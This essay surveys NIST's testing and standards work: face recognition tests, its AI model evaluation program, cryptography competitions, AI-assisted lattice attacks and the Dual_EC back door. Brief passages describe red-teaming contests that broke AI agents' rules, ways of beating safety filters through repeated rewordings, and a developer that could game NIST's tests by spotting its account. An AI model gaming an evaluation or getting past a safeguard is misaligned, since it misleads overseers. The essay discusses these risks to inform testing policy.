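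Once enough companies are on the list, staying off it looks bad. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reports that Rank One, which had scored well, told buyers to avoid several prominent rivals because they hadn't submitted anything for verification in three years or more. NIST could hardly have given that advice itself, because it promises not to recommend products.

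Despite the pressure to take part, Amazon stayed out of NIST's 2019 study while it was selling face recognition to American police. Microsoft and the Chinese companies SenseTime, Hikvision and Tencent participated. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, Craig Watson, who managed NIST's biometrics group, said that Amazon's software ran in the cloud and didn't work with NIST's procedures, but that the company and NIST were discussing how to test it.

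Amazon was meanwhile in a public dispute over its software's accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had used the software to compare members of Congress with mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the testers had left the threshold at the default of 80%, although its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a dangerous default was itself a problem. A NIST score at a fixed false match rate would have settled at least the measurement part of this dispute.

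### Criticisms of the tests

Critics have said for years that tests on good portraits are a poor guide to everyday use. Grother and colleagues replied that large differences in false matches appeared even on good photos, and that the border pictures they used fell well short of the standard. They also said that many real uses, such as passport checks and mugshot searches, involve good portraits, partly because the FBI and others had worked since the 1990s to improve them. NIST has also tested software on degraded video, including footage shot from more than 300 meters away.

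This reply works for passports but not for a photo from a shop camera. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system for mugshots missed one match in 500, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk photos with visa photos. Surveillance images can be much worse. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he didn't commit after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the US.

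Police investigators often set the threshold to zero, so that the software always returns, say, the 50 most similar faces, and a person chooses among them. The false alarm rate is then 100% for anyone who isn't in the database, and the outcome depends on the person's judgment, which the study didn't test. NIST also doesn't test finished products, and the software it receives can be a prototype that the company never sells. It advises owners to measure their own system on their own images, but a small police department is unlikely to have the staff to do this.

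Vendors could also tune their software to the test. Hidden photos make this difficult, and because a company can submit only one entry every four months, it gets just three sets of scores a year to learn from. For one fingerprint test, NIST reserves the right to refuse software designed to game it. These measures are strong protections against memorizing the photos, but they can't stop a company from concentrating on the categories that buyers look at.

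Better tests can't answer the objection that accuracy doesn't make a use legitimate. Chinese authorities have used face recognition widely to watch the Uyghurs, and more accurate software would make that surveillance more effective. In October 2019 NIST's sister agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted exports to SenseTime and Hikvision over their role in it. Two months later both companies appeared in NIST's study. NIST regards its results as information for people who make such decisions, and it sets no pass mark. Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic difference was tolerable in any biometric application. When the pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, the Federal Trade Commission, which unlike NIST is a regulator, banned it from using the technology for five years.

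### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST applied the same plan to general AI models with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, rather than the AI center. According to NIST (2026), providers submit models, NIST tests them on hidden data, and a public leaderboard lists each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty. Unlike in the face tests, outsiders also supply the tests. A data provider, such as a laboratory with unpublished measurements, gives NIST a dataset and a task, and learns how leading models do on it without running an evaluation itself.

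Anyone who accepts the rules can submit any model that fits NIST's interface. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that NIST will protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material. NIST takes models first come, first served, and expects to accept very few in the initial phase. It eventually wants hundreds of tests.

The program started with three, all of which ask a model to interpret images. In one, the model looks at electrical measurements of a quantum dot, a tiny structure that can trap single electrons, and gives the probability that the picture shows one dot, two or none. In another, it decides whether software has correctly identified all the listed variants in a stretch of human DNA. The last asks whether three frames from a video show a public safety emergency. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single entry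 in mid-August, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from fall 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

| Test | Items | Measure | Score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| DNA variants | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety video | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

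The model did slightly worse on the DNA test than a coin toss, which would score 0.5. The results cover only one unnamed model, so they allow no comparison and are mainly evidence that NIST's testing process works. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. A face recognition score is easier to use because the test closely resembles what the product is used for. Few customers choose a general model for how well it reads quantum dots, so the leading AI companies have less reason to enter these tests than Idemia or ROC had to enter the face recognition evaluations.

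### When the product stays on the company's servers

The face tests are trustworthy largely because NIST holds the software itself. In a separate test of programs that look for sabotaged AI models, NIST runs each entry on a machine with no network connection, so nothing about the test can leak out. A model like Claude or GPT normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and NIST can test it only by sending questions there. The developer could then keep the questions, and NIST would have at most a contractual promise that it wouldn't.

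NIST would also lose control over what it is testing. A face recognition file stays the same, so NIST can run it again if it finds a mistake in its own procedure. A company can replace a closed model at any time, so a score from March may describe a version that nobody can use in June. The company could also recognize NIST's account and give it more computing power than ordinary customers get. Even an honest company would have to decide whether to submit the model alone or with the hidden instructions and safety filters that customers use it with, which change its behavior.

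NIST could partly address this problem by asking for the model's files and running them in a secure facility, which is easy for open-weight models. But the files of a leading closed model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and running them takes expensive hardware. NIST could also buy access as an ordinary customer and check that it gets the same results. This wouldn't work for an unreleased model, which NIST can access only if the developer agrees.

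Another option is to retire each hidden question after one use. That would protect the test, but it would require a steady supply of new questions, which are harder to get than the photographs used in the face program. Border officers and consulates produce millions of new photographs in their routine work, already labeled with the person's identity. Hard questions for an AI model have to come from experts, who need time to write them and usually want to be paid.

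## Choosing encryption standards by open competition

When NIST chooses an encryption standard, it publishes every candidate's design and invites anyone to try to break it, whereas in its face recognition tests it keeps both the software and the photographs secret. It adopted the open method because of suspicion around its first encryption standard, which dates from the 1970s, when NIST was still NBS.

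### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974 NBS publicly asked for an algorithm to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted the only suitable one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes, reviewed it for NBS, and in 1977 a modified version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

An encryption algorithm scrambles data using a secret key. Anyone who tries every possible key will eventually find the right one, so there must be too many keys to try them all. DES had a 56-bit key, which allows 2⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion. IBM had used 128 bits in an earlier design. IBM had also changed the tables that do much of the scrambling, and neither the company nor the government would explain how the tables were chosen. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a key short enough that it could try every possibility, and that it had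 hidden a weakness in the tables.

Concerns about the DES key were justified. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day, so a rich government could afford to break DES. By 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

The tables turned out to be a strength. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful new way of attacking ciphers, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith explained that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier, designed the tables to withstand it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Throughout that time, outsiders had no way to tell whether the secrecy was protective or harmful.

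### How the AES competition worked

In 1997 NIST set out to replace DES with an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published draft requirements and took comments on them before asking for designs. Candidates had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST would judge them first on security, then on speed, memory use and qualities such as simplicity. Anyone in the world could enter, but entrants had to supply a full specification, working code and their own analysis of possible attacks, and agree to give up royalties if they won.

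NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, and the entrants and other cryptographers began attacking them. Audience members found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, during its presentation. A year later NIST cut the field to five. Attendees at a conference in April 2000 filled in a questionnaire about the finalists. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 86 favorable answers and 10 unfavorable ones, while IBM's MARS got 13 favorable and 84 unfavorable.

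NIST chose Rijndael that October and explained the choice in a report of more than 100 pages. It judged all five finalists to be secure enough, so Rijndael won largely because it performed well across many kinds of hardware. Some cryptographers would have preferred Serpent, a slower finalist with a larger safety margin. But the losing teams had seen the same evidence as NIST and mostly accepted the result. Rijndael's Belgian origin also helped, because it made it harder to imagine that Americans had planted a secret weakness in the design.

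NIST ran a similar competition for a hash function, an algorithm that reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. Chinese researchers led by Wang Xiaoyun had found serious attacks on older hash functions in 2004 and 2005, and cryptographers feared that SHA-2, the newest standard, would also prove vulnerable. NIST chose Keccak in 2012, partly because it worked so differently from SHA-2 that one attack was unlikely to defeat both.

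The following year NIST proposed changing Keccak's settings to make it faster but somewhat less secure. Cryptographers objected that this was no longer quite the algorithm they had tested, and NIST dropped the proposal. The older standard, SHA-2, held up better than people had feared, so most software kept using it even though Keccak had won the competition.

| | Call for entries | Accepted entries | Main selection | First final standard |
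|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997 | 15 | October 2000 | November 2001 |
| SHA-3 | 2007 | 51 | October 2012 | August 2015 |
| Post-quantum | 2016 | 69 | July 2022 | August 2024 |

### The post-quantum selection

AES requires both sides to have the same secret key. To agree on one over the internet, computers use public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break the two main kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but a spy agency can store encrypted traffic now and read it later if someone does.

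In December 2016 NIST asked for post-quantum algorithms to replace those used for agreeing on keys and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It avoided calling this a competition because it expected to choose several winners. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017) lists six conferences on the candidates between April 2018 and September 2025. Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads the work, said that newly discovered flaws had eliminated at least one algorithm in every round (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*).

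In July 2022 NIST selected Kyber for agreeing on keys, and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. In August 2024 it published standards for Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+, renaming them ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Because Kyber and Dilithium both rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for Kyber in March 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (December 2026) noted that the backup was still unfinished.

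### How Rainbow and SIKE fell

Two of the breaks came late in the competition. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, hid its secret in a large system of quadratic equations. By 2020 it was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Larger keys would have made the scheme more secure, but Rainbow's keys were already very large, and NIST dropped it.

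SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, used a path between elliptic curves as its secret and had unusually small keys. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept it for a fourth round of study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven posted an attack that broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core and the largest in about 21 hours.

Breaking even the smallest version should have been as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key, which means up to 2¹²⁸ guesses. A core running at 2.6 billion cycles a second gets through

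62 × 60 × 2.6 billion ≈ 10 trillion ≈ 2⁴³ cycles

in 62 minutes. Even if an AES guess took only one cycle, SIKE would have fallen short of its target by a factor of 2⁸⁵. The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to encryption. Cryptographers had studied SIKE's underlying idea for 11 years without making the connection.

This was a success for open competition, since the attacks came before NIST had standardized either scheme. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an ordinary elliptic-curve scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both. The timing was still uncomfortably close. NIST carried 15 schemes into the third round in July 2020, and within about two years at least three of them had suffered serious attacks. Surviving for years is good evidence that a scheme is secure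 only if people with the right knowledge have tried to break it, and for SIKE that knowledge came from a specialized area of pure mathematics.

### The dispute over Kyber

The most prominent critic of the post-quantum process is Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago who worked on several candidates, including a rival to Kyber. In October 2023 he accused NIST of a basic mistake in judging Kyber-512, the smallest version. NIST required it to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key. Estimates of the computation needed to break it were close to that threshold, and NIST argued that moving data in and out of an enormous memory would also add heavily to an attacker's work.

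Bernstein complained that NIST had multiplied two amounts of work that it should have added. As a simplified example, suppose an attack has 2⁹⁰ steps, and each step takes 2³⁰ operations for computing and the equivalent of 2⁴⁰ operations for fetching data. The total is 2⁹⁰ × (2³⁰ + 2⁴⁰), or about 2¹³⁰. Multiplying all three numbers gives 2¹⁶⁰, which makes the scheme look about a billion times safer than it is.

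Moody told New Scientist that he respected Bernstein's opinion but disagreed. He said the question had no scientifically certain answer and that Kyber-512 met NIST's requirement. Nobody knows what memory on that scale would cost. But an agency that asks to be trusted because it is open should publish a calculation that others can repeat line by line, and NIST's explanation on this point was hard to follow. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem, because Kyber's designers recommend the next size up, which the main web browsers use.

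Bernstein also sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the NSA's role, and said the records he obtained showed more involvement than NIST had disclosed. NIST replied that it consults the NSA but makes its own decisions. Cryptographers had reason to be wary, because documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating random numbers. Open competition limits what the NSA could do in secret, since outsiders design and attack the candidates, but it doesn't show how NIST weighs them in private.

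### From publication to near-universal use

AES and ML-KEM are both Federal Information Processing Standards, which bind only federal agencies. They spread beyond those agencies through federal purchasing, because a company that wants to sell encryption to an agency needs a certificate for its cryptographic module, the part of the product that does the encrypting. An accredited private laboratory runs the module on test inputs and compares the outputs with the correct answers. It also examines how the module stores and erases keys and how it responds when it detects a fault. NIST and its Canadian partner agency then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. Agencies must treat data encrypted by an uncertified module as unencrypted.

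Few companies want to maintain one product for the government and another for everyone else, so banks and hospitals get the same algorithms as the government. Chip makers then build them into hardware. Intel added instructions for AES in 2010, which made it faster than most alternatives and gave programmers another reason to use it. The weak point is the wait for certificates, which has often been more than a year. A security fix can require a new review, so a certified product may be less safe than the updated version.

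NIST also sets dates for retiring old algorithms. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October, contains the current plan. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), after 2030 NIST will deprecate public-key algorithms that are vulnerable to quantum computers, so agencies will use them at their own risk, and after 2035 it will disallow them. Ivezic (2026) points out in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the dates apply to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size, and that hybrids of old and new algorithms will be able to get certificates.

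The requirements to adopt post-quantum cryptography come from other parts of government. An executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). OMB told agencies to migrate in phases and send it their plans (Kelley, 2026, *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption*). NIST's standards don't bind national security systems, but the NSA has adopted ML-KEM and ML-DSA for them. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

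Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set themselves an earlier deadline of 2029. EconoTimes cites an October 2026 Government Accountability Office report that found none of 24 major agencies had fully carried out three preparatory practices. NIST estimates that the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to reach all the technology in use.

### AI joins the attackers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published several results on lattices, found with help from unreleased Claude models. The most striking was a quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their assessment came out the same day as the results.

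*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews incidents in cryptography, concluded that the attack does not practically threaten either standard. Even against their smallest versions, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, while the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible.

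The result matters because the attack's cost grows more slowly than cryptographers had expected. They had thought the cost of attacking a lattice scheme of this type would rise roughly exponentially with its block size, *n*, but the new attack's cost rises more like *n* to the power log *n*. When *n* doubles from 256 to 512, 2ⁿ goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², while *n* to the power log₂ *n* goes only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. These figures illustrate the growth and leave out the factors that make the real attack so expensive. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks, so they don't scale in the way that would favor the attack.

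CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. The group recommends continuing the migration, using hybrids, and standardizing more algorithms with different foundations, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic found no such attack on lattices without the extra structure that makes ML-KEM fast. NIST had considered FrodoKEM, which uses these simpler lattices, but dropped it in 2022, largely because it was slower and needed more data. That decision was reasonable at the time, but those drawbacks now look small next to the protection FrodoKEM could offer against attacks on the extra structure.

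Anthropic (2026) reported a more serious finding in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, saying that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They have told the government and are keeping their methods secret.

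Neither they nor the government named the algorithms. Much of the speculation concerns P-256, an elliptic curve that much of the web relies on. Johnson reported that Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting some certificates that depend on it from 15 March 2027, and that Google didn't say why. The NSA designed P-256, and NIST adopted it around 2000 without a competition. Researchers outside government have had about 25 years to attack it, so if the speculation is right, AI found something they had missed despite a great deal of scrutiny.

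NIST (2026) responded with a brief statement on 3 December, saying that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organizations to speed up their migration and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. The privacy and security expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. He wants NIST to speak for the government on this because many cryptographers distrust the NSA.

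The NSA has instead taken a larger role. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves.

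There is a good case for withholding a working attack on P-256 for a few months while websites replace it, but a permanent rule of withholding attacks would undermine the way NIST chooses standards. If the best attackers are AI models and the NSA sees their results first, the lack of a published attack on a candidate is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Users would again have to trust an agency that might know more than it would tell them, as they did with DES.

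### Could NIST run an AI competition?

An AI competition could, for example, select a filter that stops models from helping people make chemical weapons. NIST could publish the criteria, such as how many dangerous requests a filter must block and how many ordinary chemistry questions it may refuse. Companies and universities would submit designs and try to break each other's, and NIST would eliminate the weak ones and explain its choice.

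An open competition for AI safeguards would probably attract people to attack them. In the spring of 2025, the security company Gray Swan offered prizes for making AI agents break their rules, and participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, more than 60,000 of which succeeded. But the incentives are worse than in cryptography, where breaking a finalist can establish a researcher's career and harms no one if nobody uses the design yet. Publishing a new way around a chemical weapons filter is dangerous if similar filters already protect public models. The developer may also patch the flaw within days, which leaves the finder with little lasting credit. Companies also have less reason to expose their own filters to rivals, who could learn from them and advertise their failures.

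It is also unclear what would count as breaking an AI filter. A cipher is broken if any method is much faster than trying every key. Against AES with a 128-bit key, a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second for 32 years would have about a one in 340 billion chance of finding the key. No AI filter comes close to that level of security. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting through (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). NIST would have to decide how much failure to accept, and that depends on what a chemist could learn from the model, which changes with each new model.

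The AES specification has stayed essentially the same since 2001, and the algorithm is secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key is secret. But someone with a copy of an AI filter can test millions of wordings against it in private. Open review would therefore make competing filters easier to beat, although a filter that survived would deserve more trust than any in use today.

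A competition to choose an AI filter would also be slow. NIST took between three and six years from each call for entries to its main selection, and an attack broke Rainbow more than four years into the post-quantum process. A filter chosen at that pace would protect models its designers had never seen. AI could speed up the attacks. CIRG used AI models to optimize Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it would need, and finished its first assessment in two weeks. But a standard requires confidence that no attack exists, which takes much longer to gain than checking a known attack.

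Open competition suits parts of AI testing that are closer to cryptography. When NIST tests a closed model on the developer's servers, it can't be sure that it is testing the model customers use. A protocol that let the developer prove the two are the same without revealing the model would have a precise specification and a clear definition of failure, and it could remain useful through many generations of models. The same is true of protocols for testing a model on questions the developer never sees. Cryptographers already work on both problems, and as competitors they would have the usual reasons to attack each other's designs.

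## The Dual_EC random number generator and the loss of trust

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four random number generators, none of which it had chosen by open competition. The NSA had designed one of them, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator, or Dual_EC. Dual_EC very probably contained a back door that let the NSA predict its output, and NIST kept it in the standard for years after cryptographers warned of the possibility.

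Computers make secret keys out of random numbers. They collect a little true randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and a generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. Some of these numbers become keys, while others are sent unencrypted over the internet, for instance to label a connection. Anyone who can work out the secret numbers from the public ones can read the traffic, however good the encryption is.

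### How Dual_EC entered the standard

Most of what the public knows about this history comes from two sources. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) is a review by outside experts. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the story from drafts and emails, many of which NIST had to release under the Freedom of Information Act. Bernstein later attacked NIST's handling of Kyber, so he is hardly neutral, but readers can check the emails themselves.

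The NSA brought Dual_EC to X9, a private committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. X9 had been working on random number generators since 1998, with an editor from NIST, and it added Dual_EC in 2003. Two years later NIST began turning X9's draft into its own guideline. Outsiders had to pay for X9's standards, and NIST's John Kelsey later admitted that their "public review" was "not very public".

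Dual_EC also entered the international standard. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft without it. The United States objected to the whole document and attached 153 pages of X9's text as a replacement. The International Organization for Standardization largely adopted that text in 2005.

Kelsey was an expert on other kinds of cryptography. In the margin of one draft he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could check the passage. The published guideline listed Kelsey and a NIST colleague as its authors and didn't identify the NSA as Dual_EC's designer.

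### Two points and a secret number

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding *s* copies of a point P gives *s*P. A computer can calculate *s*P quickly even if *s* has 78 digits, but nobody has published a practical way to find *s* from P and *s*P.

Dual_EC uses two fixed public points, P and Q, usually on the P-256 curve, and a secret number *s*, called the state. Write x(A) for the horizontal coordinate of a point A, which is a 256-bit number. At each step the generator computes

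output: *r* = x(*s*Q)

next state: *s*′ = x(*s*P)

The generator drops the first 16 bits of *r* and releases the other 240. Someone who sees *r* can't find *s*, so they shouldn't be able to find *s*′ either.

But on this curve there is always some number *d* for which P = *d*Q, and a person who knows *d* doesn't need *s*. From *r* they work out the point R = *s*Q and multiply it by *d*:

*d*R = *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

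The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. (Two points on the curve share the coordinate *r*, but both give the same next state.) With that state, the attacker can run the generator and produce every later number, including the secret ones.

Calculating *d* from P and Q is as hard as calculating *s* from P and *s*P. But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number and multiplied P by it to get Q, which would make *d* easy to work out. The resulting Q would look like any other point.

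### What the dropped bits cost an attacker

The attacker has to guess the 16 missing bits of *r*, which have 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. About half of them fail immediately because no point on the curve has that coordinate. Each of the rest gives a candidate for the next state, which the attacker checks against the generator's next output. The whole search takes seconds. If the generator had dropped 128 bits, the attacker would have faced 2¹²⁸ possibilities and the back door would have been useless.

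Real software often reveals fewer than 240 bits at a time, which slows the attack. In 2014 Bernstein, his colleagues and seven other researchers tried the attack on software that protects web connections. They didn't know *d* for the official points, so they substituted their own.

| Software | Possibilities to check | Longest time on 16 processors |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE (C version) | 2¹⁶ | Under 3 seconds |
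| RSA BSAFE (Java version) | 2³² | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel, from a single connection | 2³⁴ | About 3 hours |

An intelligence agency would have far more than 16 processors. The team also examined a government-certified version of OpenSSL, a free and widely used library. It failed its own self-test whenever they switched Dual_EC on, so probably nobody had ever used Dual_EC with it, and the certification process had missed the fault.

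### The warnings

NIST heard about two separate problems with Dual_EC, a bias in its output and a back door. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven soon strengthened his result. NIST could have fixed the bias by dropping more bits from each output, which would also have closed the back door. The NSA said no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted that.

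The other problem was where the points came from. Kelsey asked about this in October 2004. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual_EC at a NIST workshop that summer, replied that Q was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Anyone who knew that private key could calculate *d*. He added that Q could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

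In 2005, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft told X9 about the possible back door. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certificates. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but it recommended against doing so, and its certification rules accepted only the NSA's points. Because federal agencies need certified products, the purchasing rule that had spread AES now favored products that used the NSA's points, whose origin was secret.

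In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the attack in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main annual conference. They said only that a back door was possible. When the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired* that November, NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and left the algorithm in place.

NIST had also changed the algorithm five months before the talk, in a way that helped an attacker. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014. In the 2006 version, software could mix extra input, such as the time, into the state before each request. The next state was then x(*t*P), where *t* combined *s* with the extra input, but an attacker could use *d* to compute only x(*s*P). The 2007 version updated the state once more at the end of each request,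 before any new input went in, so the attacker could use *d* to find the next state again. The official reason was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have done that without repairing the back door.

### The 2013 disclosures

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The documents described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC. It removed the algorithm from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015.

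More than 50 certified products included Dual_EC, although cryptographers had assumed that hardly anyone used such a slow and suspect generator. It was also the default in BSAFE, which the security company RSA sold to other software makers. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

Someone other than the designer can also exploit a back door. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, which used Dual_EC with a different Q from the standard's. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another, presumably one whose *d* the intruder knew, so changing one number could give the intruder control of the whole mechanism.

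### What is documented about the NSA's intent

The record shows that the NSA designed Dual_EC, supplied the points, opposed generating Q openly and had a program for weakening standards. The evidence for the payment to RSA comes from Reuters' reporting. The claim that the NSA kept *d* and used it is an inference, because nobody outside the agency has produced *d* or a message that the agency decrypted with it. The claim that the NSA defended the bias and wanted the 2007 change to protect the back door is also an inference.

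Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, offered an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow, and told NIST that others could use any points they liked. This fits the NSA's request about existing devices but is hard to reconcile with paying a company to make Dual_EC the default for its customers. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, noted that random number generators don't have to match each other, so NIST could have given everyone else new points without affecting the NSA's devices.

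The other reviewers differed in how sure they were. Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA algorithm, thought a back door almost certain, and Princeton's Edward Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of a deliberate attempt in what NIST had told them. A deliberate back door is still by far the best explanation of the whole record, especially the order not to discuss a safer way of choosing Q.

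### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee for the review, and the committee recruited seven outside experts, who wrote separate assessments. The experts praised NIST for being frank, but they had only about two months and worked mainly from NIST's own presentations. The NSA sent nobody to their main meeting and was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release. Preneel, one of the experts, concluded that NIST had been negligent and that he couldn't tell whether it had been complicit.

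The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more technical staff, use open competitions where appropriate, and be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted". The experts were blunter. Felten wrote that NIST had "deferred extensively to NSA" and had no elliptic curve specialist on staff at the time. Its cryptographers were short of time and focused on the generators they understood. Rivest counted "just a handful of cryptographers" at NIST and suggested about 40, or at least two for each standard.

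NIST could have avoided this mistake without a specialist, although more staff would have helped. It knew about the possible back door in 2005 and could have chosen new points in a public ceremony. One NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered that question from the mathematics alone, without having to decide how far it trusted the NSA.

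### The reforms and whom they bind

NIST (2015) told the committee in February that it had an extra $6 million for its cryptographic work and planned to revise its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. It also said it was creating an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its own procedures.

NIST (2016) set out its new procedures in NISTIR 7977. NIST promises to name any agency whose employees design an algorithm, explain the origin of any constants (such as P and Q), and publish and answer all comments on drafts, including the NSA's. These rules would have exposed most of what went wrong with Dual_EC. If the law protects some of this information, NIST will try to publish a summary instead. Technical staff from NIST and the NSA still meet every month, and NIST says it will acknowledge comments from those meetings too.

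NISTIR 7977 binds only NIST, and compliance is up to NIST because no outside body enforces the document. The final text also omits the appeals mechanism. NIST promised to review and update the document every five years, but the publication history in NIST (2016) lists only the original version from March 2016. NIST may have reviewed the text and found nothing to change. It still relies on the document, and NIST (2021), a web page on reviewing standards that was updated in July 2026, refers readers to it.

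The NSA's role in the process has a firmer basis, in federal law. The U.S. Code's *Computer standards program* section requires NIST to consult several agencies, including the NSA, partly so that NIST's standards complement those for national security systems. The Code also reserves at least one seat for the NSA on the board that advises NIST on information security. Representative Alan Grayson tried to remove the duty to consult in 2014, but it remains in force. Congress also requires NIST to take public comments, but most of the safeguards against undue influence are NIST's own policy.

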